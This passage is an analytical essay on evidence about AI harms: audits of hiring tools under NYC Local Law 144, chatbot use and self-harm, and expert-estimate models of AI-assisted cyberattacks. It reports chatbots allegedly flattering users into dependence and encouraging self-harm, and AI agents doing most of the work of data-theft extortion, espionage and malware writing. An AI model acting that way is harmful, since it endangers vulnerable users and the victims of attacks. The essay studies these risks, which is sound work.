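New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires employers that screen candidates with an automated tool to have an independent auditor examine the tool every year and to publish a summary of the audit. Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (2023) rule, the auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get its impact ratio.

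Suppose a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women. The impact ratio for women is

24% ÷ 30% = 0.80.

US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. This tool just passes, and would fail if it selected one fewer woman in every thousand. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.50 and still comply.

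A paired audit compares an application with its copy, whereas a selection rate compares different people, who may have applied for different jobs. Suppose the tool screens for two jobs and selects 40% of applicants for the first and 20% for the second, regardless of sex:

| | First job | Second job | Both jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men selected | 200 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 300 of 1,000 (30%) |
| Women selected | 80 of 200 | 160 of 800 | 240 of 1,000 (24%) |

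The ratio is 0.80, although the software ignores sex. The whole gap arises because a larger share of the women than of the men applied for the job that is harder to get.

The mix of applicants can also hide bias. Suppose the tool still selects 40% and 20% of men, but only 30% and 15% of women:

| | First job | Second job | Both jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men selected | 80 of 200 | 160 of 800 | 240 of 1,000 (24%) |
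| Women selected | 180 of 600 | 60 of 400 | 240 of 1,000 (24%) |

The overall ratio is now a perfect 1.00, but within each job it is 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule.

Reporting each job separately would solve both problems, but the law lets auditors pool data from different jobs and even different employers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) separately analyzes 1,746 positions that received 4.2 million real applications, all through one vendor, pymetrics. About 11% of the positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants, and those positions received 26% of Black applicants' applications. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026), describing what appears to be the same research, reports that about 40,000 more applications from Black and Asian candidates would have advanced if all racial groups had been recommended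 at equal rates. That figure measures the size of the gap, but it does not mean that the software turned down 40,000 applications because of race, since applicants for the same job can differ in other ways.

Paired audits, conversely, can miss a gap that selection rates would show. Suppose a tool rejects applicants without a degree, though the job doesn't need one, and one group has fewer graduates. Both applications in every pair list the same degree, so the audit finds no difference in how the tool treats them.

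### How far to trust the published audits

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent more than a year looking for audits published under the law and found 116 (*Auditing the Audits*, 2025). About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one. The researchers struggled to identify the job in 62% of the audits, so readers can't check those audits for the kind of mixing in the tables above. A few audits used invented data, which can't show how a tool treats people. In one of them, a random number generator had produced the applicants' scores.

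Most audits also lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose the first example above included another 100 applicants who did not state their sex. If all of them were women whom the tool rejected, the selection rate for women would be 240 out of 1,100, and the impact ratio would be 0.73. If all of them were women whom it selected, the ratio would be 1.03. Gerchick and colleagues calculated similar bounds and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.80. They accept that applicants with missing data are unlikely to all come from one group. When they assumed that these applicants resembled the others, the figure fell to 28%.

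In 53% of the audits, at least one reported ratio was below 0.80. A low ratio is a reason to examine the tool more closely, but it does not prove bias, because the mix of applicants can have a large effect on the ratio. Auditors have told other researchers that they had trouble getting the data they needed.

The city did little to check the audits. The New York State Comptroller, who reviews public agencies, examined how the department enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology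 office.

In June 2025 the department's commissioner, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told a city council committee that the department had not received many complaints about the law, and acknowledged that it had no expertise in AI or discrimination (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). The small number of complaints means little, because when the Comptroller's staff tried to complain through the city's hotline, 75% of their calls never reached the department.

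Timko and Schmidt of DCI, a firm that carries out these audits, describe the city's reply in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better reviews of published audits. It declined to study why there were so few complaints, to look for violations that nobody had complained about, or to fully investigate the violations that the Comptroller had found. Its claim about non-compliance is hard to accept because it had mostly not looked for violations.

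A good ratio in a published audit is thus weak evidence that a tool is fair. The Comptroller's count doesn't show how common violations are either, because all 32 companies had published an audit, so it left out employers that ignored the law altogether. Enforcement may improve. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a more aggressive department under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, with more staff and a new data division.

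### From the score to the job

Neither kind of audit reveals much about the last arrow in the usual map, from scores to people hired. A biased tool does little harm if recruiters ignore its scores, but a small gap in scores could decide who gets an interview if they interview only the top ten candidates. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that Local Law 144 does not specify whether an audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring decision.

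The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule human judgment. An employer must therefore judge how strong this arrow is before deciding whether it needs an audit. If it considers the arrow weak, it will publish nothing for outsiders to check.

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) comes closer to testing this causal link. It compares manual search by recruiters, automatic matching, and a combination of the two on a real recruitment platform. The recruiters' own lists were fairer to both genders than the automatic ones, and more deliberation made them fairer still. Recruiters can therefore affect how fair a list is, but to measure how far they follow a score, an employer would have to randomly vary the scores that recruiters see.

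Laboratory applications may also differ from real ones. To address this, Gao and colleagues used real job postings and built work histories as earlier experiments on employers had. But they gave the models a short structured profile, required one-word answers, and switched off reasoning in the GPT-5 models. The setting can greatly affect the results. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which instructions not to discriminate stopped working once the prompts included realistic context, and interview rates favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points.

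Real applicants also increasingly write their résumés with AI. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found that language models tend to choose résumés they wrote over those written by people, even when quality is similar. If one group uses chatbots more than another, this could produce a gap in interview rates that an audit using pairs of identical résumés would not detect.

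The last difficulty is that a name can suggest education, income or citizenship as well as a group, so a model that reacts to a name may be reacting to one of those. Keita and colleagues used at least 670 different full names per group, which stops a few unusual names from driving the result but doesn't help if most names in a group carry the same associations. Wang and colleagues avoided names by stating the group outright, but few real résumés state the applicant's race, and a model might treat such a label as a cue to avoid discrimination.

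Keita and colleagues also changed the pronouns and descriptions along with the name. For example, male versions had "technical lead" where female versions had "people manager". To separate these effects, they ran a further test on 300 résumés with four of the models. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the salary gap, and the descriptions accounted for the rest. The headline result therefore overstates the effect of the applicant's apparent gender.

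Including a résumé with no name lets an audit detect whether adding a name changes the score. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that one model rated an underqualified résumé lower when it had either a male or a female name, while another rated a well-qualified résumé higher with either. Comparing only the male and female versions would show no gender gap in these cases and would miss the effect of adding a name.

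## Chatbot use and self-harm

Most of the evidence on chatbots and self-harm comes from lawsuits, surveys and company figures, because researchers cannot assign distressed people to months of heavy chatbot use to see whether they harm themselves. In all three kinds of evidence, the distress may have come before the chatbot use.

Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe complaints that eight US states filed on 14 October 2026. The states allege that ChatGPT assisted with suicide or failed to discourage it, and that OpenAI used flattery and imitated emotion to make users dependent. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a slower process that clinicians have noticed, in which a minority of users drift into a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, sometimes after withdrawing from other people. Together these accounts give two routes:

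heavy use → dependence → less contact with people → self-harm
heavy use → harmful advice → self-harm

The rival map has no arrow from the chatbot to the harm:

heavy use ← prior distress → self-harm

Prior distress is a confounder here. Both maps predict that heavy users will harm themselves more often than other people, so finding this pattern would not show which map is right. Both could also be partly right, if distress leads people to use a chatbot that then worsens their distress.

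There is good evidence for both arrows of the rival map. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a large study in which depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on AI. Favril, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Risk factors for suicide in adults*, combined 37 studies and found that the odds of suicide were about 13 times as high for people with a mental disorder and 10 times as high for people who had harmed themselves before. Some confounding is therefore almost certain, but it is still unclear whether it explains the whole link between chatbot use and self-harm.

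### Deaths to expect if chatbots had no effect

The World Health Organization's latest estimate, on its page *Suicide data*, is that 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021. IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025) gives the rate, adjusted for age, as 8.9 per 100,000 people. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so this rate cannot include any effect it had. According to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI*, more than a billion people now use ChatGPT every week. If they died by suicide at the 2021 rate, there would be

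1,000,000,000 × 8.9 / 100,000 = 89,000 deaths a year,

or about 240 a day. This is only a rough figure, because ChatGPT's users are not a cross-section of humanity and the WHO had good death records for only 86 of 183 countries.

Most of these people would have talked to the chatbot about things like homework or recipes, but some would have talked about suicide. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With a billion weekly users, that would be 1.5 million people a week. Even if the chatbot caused none of the deaths, about 130 people a year would die by suicide in the same week as such a conversation if these users were at average risk, and about 1,300 if they were at ten times the average risk, which is plausible given the findings of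 Favril and colleagues.

Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counted 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI in December. Not all of them concern deaths, and even if they did, many more deaths than that could follow chatbot use by coincidence alone. The states' complaints would add little evidence, since the eight states share the same lawyers and Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in their complaints.

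The number of cases doesn't show that chatbots are harmless either. If they raised their users' risk of suicide by 1%, there would be 890 more deaths a year. That increase would not be noticeable in the global total, since the WHO's estimate of suicides worldwide rose by 24,000 between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Most of the families would never read the conversations or sue.

Lawsuits also leave out people whom a chatbot helped. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a survey of students who used Replika, a companion chatbot, in which 3% said it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. This is self-reported, and some of the students might have recovered without Replika, but the harm in cases that reach court might also have happened without a chatbot.

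### What a transcript can show

A single transcript can be much stronger evidence than a long list of cases. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI in August 2025 over his death. Fortune (2025) reported that he had mentioned suicide 213 times in his conversations with ChatGPT, which had mentioned it 1,275 times. OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 messages for self-harm content. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts going back several years before he first used it.

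These counts are weak evidence of how well the chatbot responded, because a message urging someone to call a crisis line also mentions suicide. The 1,275 mentions could include both the chatbot's best and worst answers. The content and order of the messages matter more than the number of mentions.

Suppose a person tells a chatbot that they will talk to a parent that evening about how they feel. The chatbot advises against it, and the person replies that they will keep quiet. Prior distress explains why they were having this conversation, but not why they changed their mind just after that answer. The exchange is therefore strong evidence for an arrow from the answer to the decision not to seek help. It does not show whether telling the parent would have saved the person. An investigator would need medical records and accounts from people who knew them to assess that, and might still be unsure.

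If the court accepts OpenAI's argument about earlier suicidal thoughts, that would establish that the confounder was present, but the chatbot could still have had an effect, because one death can have several causes. Plaintiffs in other cases deny that there was any confounder. *OpenAI faces 7 lawsuits claiming ChatGPT drove people to suicide, delusions* (Associated Press, 2025) reports allegations that ChatGPT harmed people with no prior mental health issues. If medical records supported this, the rival map would fit those cases badly, though people can be distressed for years without seeing a doctor.

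### Which came first in the surveys

*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* reports a survey of 20,847 people, of whom 10.3% used generative AI every day. Daily users had 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. Because the survey was taken at one moment, it cannot show whether use or distress came first, so the result fits both a map in which use leads to distress and one in which distress leads to use.

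Researchers can also survey people about the harmful advice itself. In a survey of 3,466 US adolescents, cited in the review of adolescent mental health, 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. Some may have misread or misremembered an answer, but the result is still evidence that chatbots give harmful advice, which is the middle node of the second route. The survey does not show how many acted on the advice.

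Researchers can better establish the order of events by surveying the same people repeatedly. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year. When they measured loneliness with a single question, more social use of chatbots predicted more loneliness later. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and think the effect may run in both directions. I would not expect a causal map of this harm to pass testing if it included only one direction.

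*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. How much people used chatbots at the start had no significant direct association with their later well-being. But those who were more engaged with chatbots at the second survey had lower well-being, and the researchers attribute most of this link to spending less time with other people.

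This fits the first route, but the researchers measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being in the same follow-up survey. They adjusted for well-being at the start, which accounts for much of the older distress but not for cases where someone became depressed in the sixth month, stopped seeing friends and turned to a chatbot. The effect is also small. A one-standard-deviation rise in engagement was associated with a fall of about 0.02 standard deviations in well-being through reduced contact with people. And 63% of the original participants did not complete the second survey, perhaps including those who had become most unwell.

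### How strong the hidden cause must be

Suppose a larger study found that heavy users were twice as likely to die by suicide as other users. Some unrecorded cause might explain the difference. *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research* (VanderWeele and Ding, 2017) introduced the E-value, which measures how strong that cause would have to be.

Let *a* be how many times as common prior distress is among heavy users as among others, and let *b* be how many times distress multiplies the risk of suicide. The most that distress can inflate the observed risk ratio is a factor of

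B = (a × b) / (a + b − 1).

To explain away a risk ratio RR completely, B has to be at least as large as RR. The E-value is the smallest strength that achieves this when *a* and *b* are equal. Setting both to E gives E² / (2E − 1) = RR, and solving for E gives

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

For a risk ratio of 2, distress could account for the whole doubling if it were about 3.4 (2 + √2) times as common among heavy users and multiplied the risk by the same factor. If either factor is smaller, the other has to be larger.

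VanderWeele and Ding describe an estimate for breastfeeding and ovarian cancer with the same E-value, 3.4, as moderately robust. That value is much less reassuring for suicide, because the second link is so strong. If a mental disorder multiplies the risk of suicide by 13, it needs to be only about 2.2 times as common among heavy users for B to reach 2.

That is the least imbalance that could ever be enough, and B reaches its maximum only under extreme conditions. With more ordinary numbers the imbalance has to be somewhat larger. In this invented example, a disorder raises the risk from five deaths per 100,000 to 65, and chatbots have no effect:

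| | 1 million light users | 1 million heavy users |
|---|---|---|
| With a mental disorder | 100,000 people, 65 deaths | 280,000 people, 182 deaths |
| Without one | 900,000 people, 45 deaths | 720,000 people, 36 deaths |
| Total deaths | 110 | 218 |

Heavy users die at almost exactly twice the rate of light users, purely because 28% of them have a disorder instead of 10%.

A gap that wide is probably unrealistic among daily users of AI in general. Their 30% higher odds of depression mean that depression is at most 1.3 times as common among them. If the same were true of mental disorders as a whole, B would be about 1.27, so these disorders could not explain a doubling. The gap could easily be much wider among people who turn to a chatbot for companionship or to talk about suicide.

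Confounding could more easily explain the association in the depression survey. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* recommends using an odds ratio directly to calculate the E-value if the outcome affects fewer than 15% of people, and taking its square root first otherwise. An odds ratio of 1.3 has an E-value of 1.9 by the first method and 1.5 by the second. Loneliness could therefore account for the result if it were 1.9 times as common among daily users and made depression 1.9 times as likely, and 1.5 might be enough for both.

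An E-value also doesn't account for chance. If the doubling had a confidence interval from 1.1 to 3.6, the E-value for the lower limit would be only 1.4. VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, recommend reporting E-values for both the estimate and the confidence limit. They also warn that even a large E-value is little evidence of causation when there are several unmeasured confounders. This is a serious problem for studies of self-harm, where loneliness, family conflict, drug use and earlier attempts could all be confounders at once.

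### What trials leave open

Random assignment removes confounding by prior distress, and several trials of chatbot use have used it. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025) reports the largest covered here, a four-week trial that randomly assigned 981 participants to text or one of two voices, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Compared with open-ended conversations, personal ones slightly increased loneliness but tended to reduce emotional dependence.

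That trial's more alarming result is that people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. But participants chose how much to use it, so this comparison is open to the same confounding as any survey, even though it comes from a randomised trial.

Smaller studies have compared chatbot use with alternatives. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* summarises a 21-day trial of 183 people that found no overall effect on social health. In a six-week study of college students, those assigned a wellness chatbot reported better well-being than those who were not. In another experiment, daily texting with a chatbot reduced loneliness less than texting with a randomly chosen student, although the human pairs had met briefly beforehand. These results count against a causal map in which a few weeks of chatbot use harms most people, but they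 do not rule out serious harm to a few.

No trial of this size could detect an effect on suicide. At the WHO suicide rate, 981 people would have about 0.007 suicides in four weeks, or one in about 150 such trials. A trial would need roughly 260,000 people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate.

Researchers running a larger trial would still have to decide whether to admit people with suicidal thoughts. Excluding them removes the people for whom the pathway is most plausible, but admitting them creates a duty to intervene in a crisis, which interrupts the pathway being studied. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), by OpenAI and MIT, lists loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence and problematic use as outcomes. A trial can test the early arrows by measuring such outcomes, but the arrow from dependence to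 self-harm needs other evidence.

### What developers could add

Developers have conversations from people whom no trial would enrol, but their published figures provide little evidence about causes. OpenAI's 0.15% is the share of users whose conversations show certain signs, and the company warns that catching enough real cases means accepting some false positives. Suppose 0.1% of users are planning suicide, and the detector catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else. It would flag 0.15% of all users, and almost half of those flags would be false alarms. OpenAI also warns that later figures may not be comparable, so a new detector could cause a rise or fall in the figure.

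OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It acknowledges some overlap between its risk groups but does not say how large it is. If attachment and suicidal planning were unrelated, about 2,250 of a billion users would show signs of both in a given week. If the actual number were much larger, the two would be associated, and the dates of the conversations would show which usually appeared first. OpenAI could publish the overlap and the order as totals, without identifying anyone. Distress could still cause both, but if signs of suicidal planning nearly always came before attachment, the first route would look much weaker.

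Testing the last arrow in the causal map requires data on outcomes, which chat logs do not contain. A developer could have a trusted third party match accounts to hospital and death records and publish only the totals. Hospital records would be especially useful because the WHO suggests there may be more than 20 suicide attempts for each adult who dies by suicide.

Such data could also distinguish between the two maps. OpenAI estimates that a 2025 update cut the rate of unsatisfactory answers in conversations about self-harm and suicide by 65%. If a company released an update like that to a random half of accounts first, prior distress would be about equally common in both halves. Fewer hospital admissions for self-harm in the half with the update would be strong evidence that the chatbot's answers affect self-harm. The company would have to justify delaying the update for the other half,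 which would be easier if it had to release the update gradually anyway.

There is a serious privacy objection to matching chatbot conversations to medical records. It would mean identifying the users, and people tell chatbots things they have told nobody else. If users knew about the matching, some of those in most distress might stop talking about their distress to the chatbot or anyone else. The states suing OpenAI already accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent.

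Asking for consent answers part of this objection. Participants in the OpenAI and MIT trial explicitly consented to having their individual data analyzed, and received $100 for taking part. But people in crisis may be the least likely to agree, and a study without them could find chatbots safe for its participants while missing harm to the people it was meant to protect.

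## Cyberattack models built from expert estimates

Criminals who use AI to break into computers have strong reasons to hide their conversations with it. Public records mostly contain attacks that succeeded or were detected, and they seldom show whether AI helped. Researchers have therefore asked experts to estimate what the records leave out.

The pathway they start from is close to the one that Chin draws:

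capable model deployed → malicious user → cyberattack → damage

Chin notes that an AI could in theory carry out the whole attack without a human, but this pathway begins with a person who intends harm. The pathway can be tested against damage figures only if someone estimates how likely each step is.

### Splitting an attack into steps

In probabilistic risk assessment, engineers list the sequences of events that could lead to an accident, estimate the probability of each event and combine the results. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) traces the method's rise to the Apollo space programme and describes how nuclear engineers use it to find sequences that could damage a reactor core. An engineer assessing a power grid can combine the failure rates of generators and transformers, but nobody can split an AI model into parts with known failure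 rates.

AI companies have mostly measured what their models can do. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue that capability scores are inputs to a risk model rather than measures of risk, because they leave out who attacks, who is attacked and how the attack causes harm.

SaferAI, the research organisation where most of them work, tried to supply those missing parts for cyberattacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models, each using the formula

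expected yearly damage = attackers × attacks per attacker × probability of success × damage per successful attack.

Their scenarios range from amateurs who redirect invoice payments to a leading state that steals weapons designs. Those in between cover data theft, the sale of stolen logins, traffic floods that knock services offline, ransomware against small and large companies, and sabotage of small and large electricity networks.

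The ransomware model for smaller companies is the most fully documented. Groups of about ten criminals break into companies with 75 to 250 employees, steal their data, encrypt their files and demand money. The researchers first estimated a baseline, in which AI gives the attackers no real help:

| Step | Most likely chance of success | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Getting into the network | 60% | 25–90% |
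| Running malicious code | 50% | 20–90% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 25–90% |
| Mapping the network | 85% | 70–95% |
| Spreading to other machines | 65% | 50–80% |
| Collecting data | 90% | 75–95% |
| Keeping remote control | 90% | 80–100% |
| Sending the data out | 85% | 70–90% |
| Encrypting files | 80% | 60–90% |

Multiplying the values in the middle column gives a 6.4% chance that an attack succeeds. Ten groups that each make 200 attempts a year would succeed about 128 times a year in total. Each successful attack does roughly $0.8 million in damage, mostly the victim's recovery costs, so the total is $102 million a year.

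If every step were at the bottom of its range, 0.1% of attacks would succeed, compared with 43% if every step were at the top. All nine steps are unlikely to be at the same end at once, unless something affects them all.

### Steps with a shared cause

A capable AI is exactly the sort of thing that could affect every step, and a Bayesian network can represent this. Here is a small one:

break-in succeeds ← capable AI → data theft succeeds

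Suppose there is an even chance that an attacker has a capable AI. With it, each step succeeds 80% of the time, and without it 20%. Each step therefore succeeds half the time on average, and someone who multiplied the averages would expect both to succeed in 25% of attacks. The correct figure is

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 34%.

The error grows with the number of steps. For five steps like these, multiplying the averages gives 3%, but the network gives 16%. Experts could estimate the average success rate of each step correctly and still underestimate the whole attack's chance of success fivefold. Touzet and colleagues warn that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to leave out such dependencies.

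The network can also use evidence about an effect to update the probability of its cause. If an investigator learns that a break-in succeeded, the chance that the attacker had a capable AI rises from 50% to 80%, and the chance that the data theft succeeds rises from 50% to 68%. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends Bayesian networks for deciding when AI makes cyber risk intolerable, partly because they can take in new evidence.

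In SaferAI's networks, arrows run from the AI's benchmark score to the steps of an attack. Experts estimate the chance of success at each step for a given score, assuming that the attacker has completed the previous step. A computer then draws random values from one expert's ranges at a time and multiplies them. It repeats this many thousands of times to produce a distribution of possible damage. This method accounts for some of the dependence between steps, but Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their networks can't calculate the chance of success at one step from success at another. An incident report that describes a single step would therefore be hard to use for updating the networks.

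### Nine experts, fifty estimates each

The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate how much AI would change the ransomware figures, and nine accepted. The researchers chose five tasks of increasing difficulty from Cybench, a benchmark of hacking-competition puzzles, and another five from BountyBench, which uses real software flaws that people had reported for rewards.

For each of five tasks, the experts imagined an AI that could solve that task and every easier one. They then estimated ten factors, such as how many groups would attack and how often those groups would get into a network, which made 50 estimates per expert. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between them. The experts then compared their reasoning in an online workshop and estimated everything again.

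An expert whose estimate is far from the rest of the group's has a reason to be less certain. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they were further from the group, and found correlations from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with an average of 0.38. These correlations measure how the experts responded to disagreement, not whether they were right, since all nine could be wrong together. One expert apparently ignored the baseline and gave a figure for AI-assisted attackers that was a third of it. Another gave the same answer for every task, however difficult.

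The experts disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, but some experts also had different causal maps in mind. Several thought AI would bring in few new ransomware groups because the main barrier is gaining the trust of criminal networks, not technical skill. One network had demanded a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected newcomers to work without a network. The experts also disagreed about whether an AI that is good at hacking would be good at negotiating a ransom. Averaging their estimates hides these differences in their causal maps.

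The link from benchmark to attack is the weakest. The researchers say that neither benchmark is a good fit for spreading through a network or for extortion, and that the size of a ransom may have little to do with either benchmark. They also had to convert real test results into their scale of difficulty, using a procedure they call imperfect. The best AI they knew of on BountyBench had solved five of the 47 tasks, which they ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty. Those ranks add up to 113 and the numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so they treated the AI as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, although it had solved only two of those. For the human experts' model, they used a task that their text ranks 13th but their table ranks 16th, which would put it above the cutoff.

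No human experts estimated the effect of AI in the other eight scenarios. Instead, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented specialists, and one human expert checked for implausible answers. In the ransomware scenario, which has both kinds of estimate, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Even so close on probabilities, the two sets of estimates could differ greatly on the increase in total damage, with the humans' figure more than ten times the model's.

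AI as capable as the best systems of late 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine models and reduced it in the other two, which cover espionage and ransomware against large companies. The seven increases are weak evidence that AI usually helps attackers, because the researchers included only scenarios where they expected it to help. For the two decreases, the language model's stated rationale was that AI tools would get in the way of skilled attackers. Its ranges were also narrower than the baseline ranges, which cut off some of the highest values and lowered the average, so part of the decrease is an artefact. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

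### What a count of attacks can refute

If experts give each of an attack's five steps a 50% chance of success, about 31 in 1,000 attacks should succeed. If the true chance is 60% at each step, about 78 in 1,000 succeed. An error of ten percentage points at each step therefore makes the damage about two and a half times as large as estimated.

Now suppose the experts predict 31 successful attacks and the records show 78. The experts were wrong somewhere, but the steps may have been easier than they thought, or there may have been more attempts:

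| | Attempts | Past step 1 | Past step 2 | Past step 3 | Past step 4 | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each step 60% likely | 1,000 | 600 | 360 | 216 | 130 | 78 |
| Each step 50% likely | 2,500 | 1,250 | 625 | 313 | 156 | 78 |

The total counts against the explanation that the experts misjudged only one step. If there were 1,000 attempts, even certain success at that step would produce only about 63 successful attacks. To test other explanations, an investigator needs to know where the failed attacks stopped, and neither criminals nor their intended victims publish much about failures. Security companies have some of this information. Murray and colleagues cite Barracuda, which detected 44% of ransomware attacks in its 2024 data as intruders spread between machines. But that figure covers only Barracuda's customers and depends on where its software is best at detecting intruders.

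The researchers compared their baseline with known ransom payments. The model, scaled up to all criminals of this type, implies about $600 million a year, and the recorded total for 2024 was $813 million. This is reasonably close, but a model with twice as many attempts and half the success rate would have matched just as well.

The researchers can't easily check their inputs against each other either. They made one estimate of the number of attempts by dividing known successes by an assumed success rate of 10%, but the steps in their own model give a rate of 6.4%. The number of successes is also ambiguous. LockBit, a ransomware network, had more than 2,500 victims over four years and about 190 affiliates, the criminals who carry out attacks using its software. That is about three victims per affiliate each year. The researchers treated each affiliate as one person, so they estimated about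 35 successes a year for a group of ten. Elsewhere they define an affiliate as the whole group, which would mean about three successes a year. Their model implies 13, which looks almost three times too low if an affiliate is one person and four times too high if it is a group.

### What threat reports show about each step

AI developers publish reports about attackers they have caught using their products. These reports are the best public evidence on individual steps of an attack, because the developer can read what the attacker asked the AI to do.

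Jackson and colleagues summarise two cases that Anthropic reported in 2025. In the first, a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organisations in a month and extort them. In the second, a Chinese state-sponsored group spied on government agencies and technology companies and used AI for 80–90% of the tactical work. Anthropic also described people who sold ransomware without knowing any cryptography. The table sorts this evidence by step.

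| Part of the pathway | What AI did | How strong the evidence is that AI changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of capable attackers | Supplied skills that the criminals lacked | Strong, if Anthropic judged their skills correctly |
| Searching for targets and flaws | Scanned thousands of entry points; found flaws | Moderate, since ordinary software can also scan |
| Getting in and moving around | Did most of the work with little supervision | Strong for the labour needed, weak for the success rate |
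| Writing malware | Wrote code that avoided detection | Strong for unskilled attackers |
| Extortion | Wrote ransom notes demanding up to $500,000 | Weak, since nobody knows if more victims paid |
| Damage per attack | Not measured | None |

An AI that carries out a step does not necessarily make that step more likely to succeed. Showing that it did would require knowing how often similar attackers fail without AI, and no threat report contains that figure. The evidence is strongest for the first row because the criminals apparently could not have done the work themselves.

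The extortion case fits SaferAI's model of data theft fairly well. In that model, late-2025 AI leads to more attacks but doesn't make each one more likely to succeed. Seventeen victims in a month is a fast pace. By comparison, two convicted LockBit affiliates had each carried out at least 12 attacks over two or three years, though LockBit attacks take more work because they usually involve encryption as well as theft. Anthropic also had a strong incentive to publish its most striking case, so 17 is probably closer to the maximum than the average.

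The espionage case fits SaferAI's model less well. In that model, late-2025 AI reduces the damage from espionage because the tools hinder the attackers. It is hard to see why a state-sponsored group would hand 80–90% of its tactical work to a tool that mostly hindered it. The case does not refute the model, because the model covers only the most capable state agencies and the percentage measures work done rather than secrets stolen. But I trust the threat report more than the language model's reasoning on this point.

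The reports also reveal a problem with how the models represent AI's contribution. The ransomware model sets the chance of finding a target and preparing tools at 100%, since an attack can't begin otherwise. AI's help with these tasks can then appear only as more attackers, more attempts or better results later in the attack. The model's figure for finding targets would lead a reader to conclude that AI made no difference there, although both Anthropic cases describe AI finding targets.

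Government agencies broadly agree with the developers. Jackson and colleagues cite warnings from the FBI, Europol and the EU's cybersecurity agency that criminals use AI for malware, fraud and research into software flaws. These warnings support the existence of the arrows but don't include rates. Developers see only the people they catch misusing their own products, so an attacker running an openly available model on a private computer would appear in none of their reports.

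*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study in which Rodriguez and others drew on more than 12,000 real cases of AI use in cyberattacks. They identified the steps that take at least 10% of an attacker's resources and examined how much cheaper AI makes them. Cost is a useful measure because it can fall long before success rates rise, although lower costs increase harm only if criminals then carry out more attacks.

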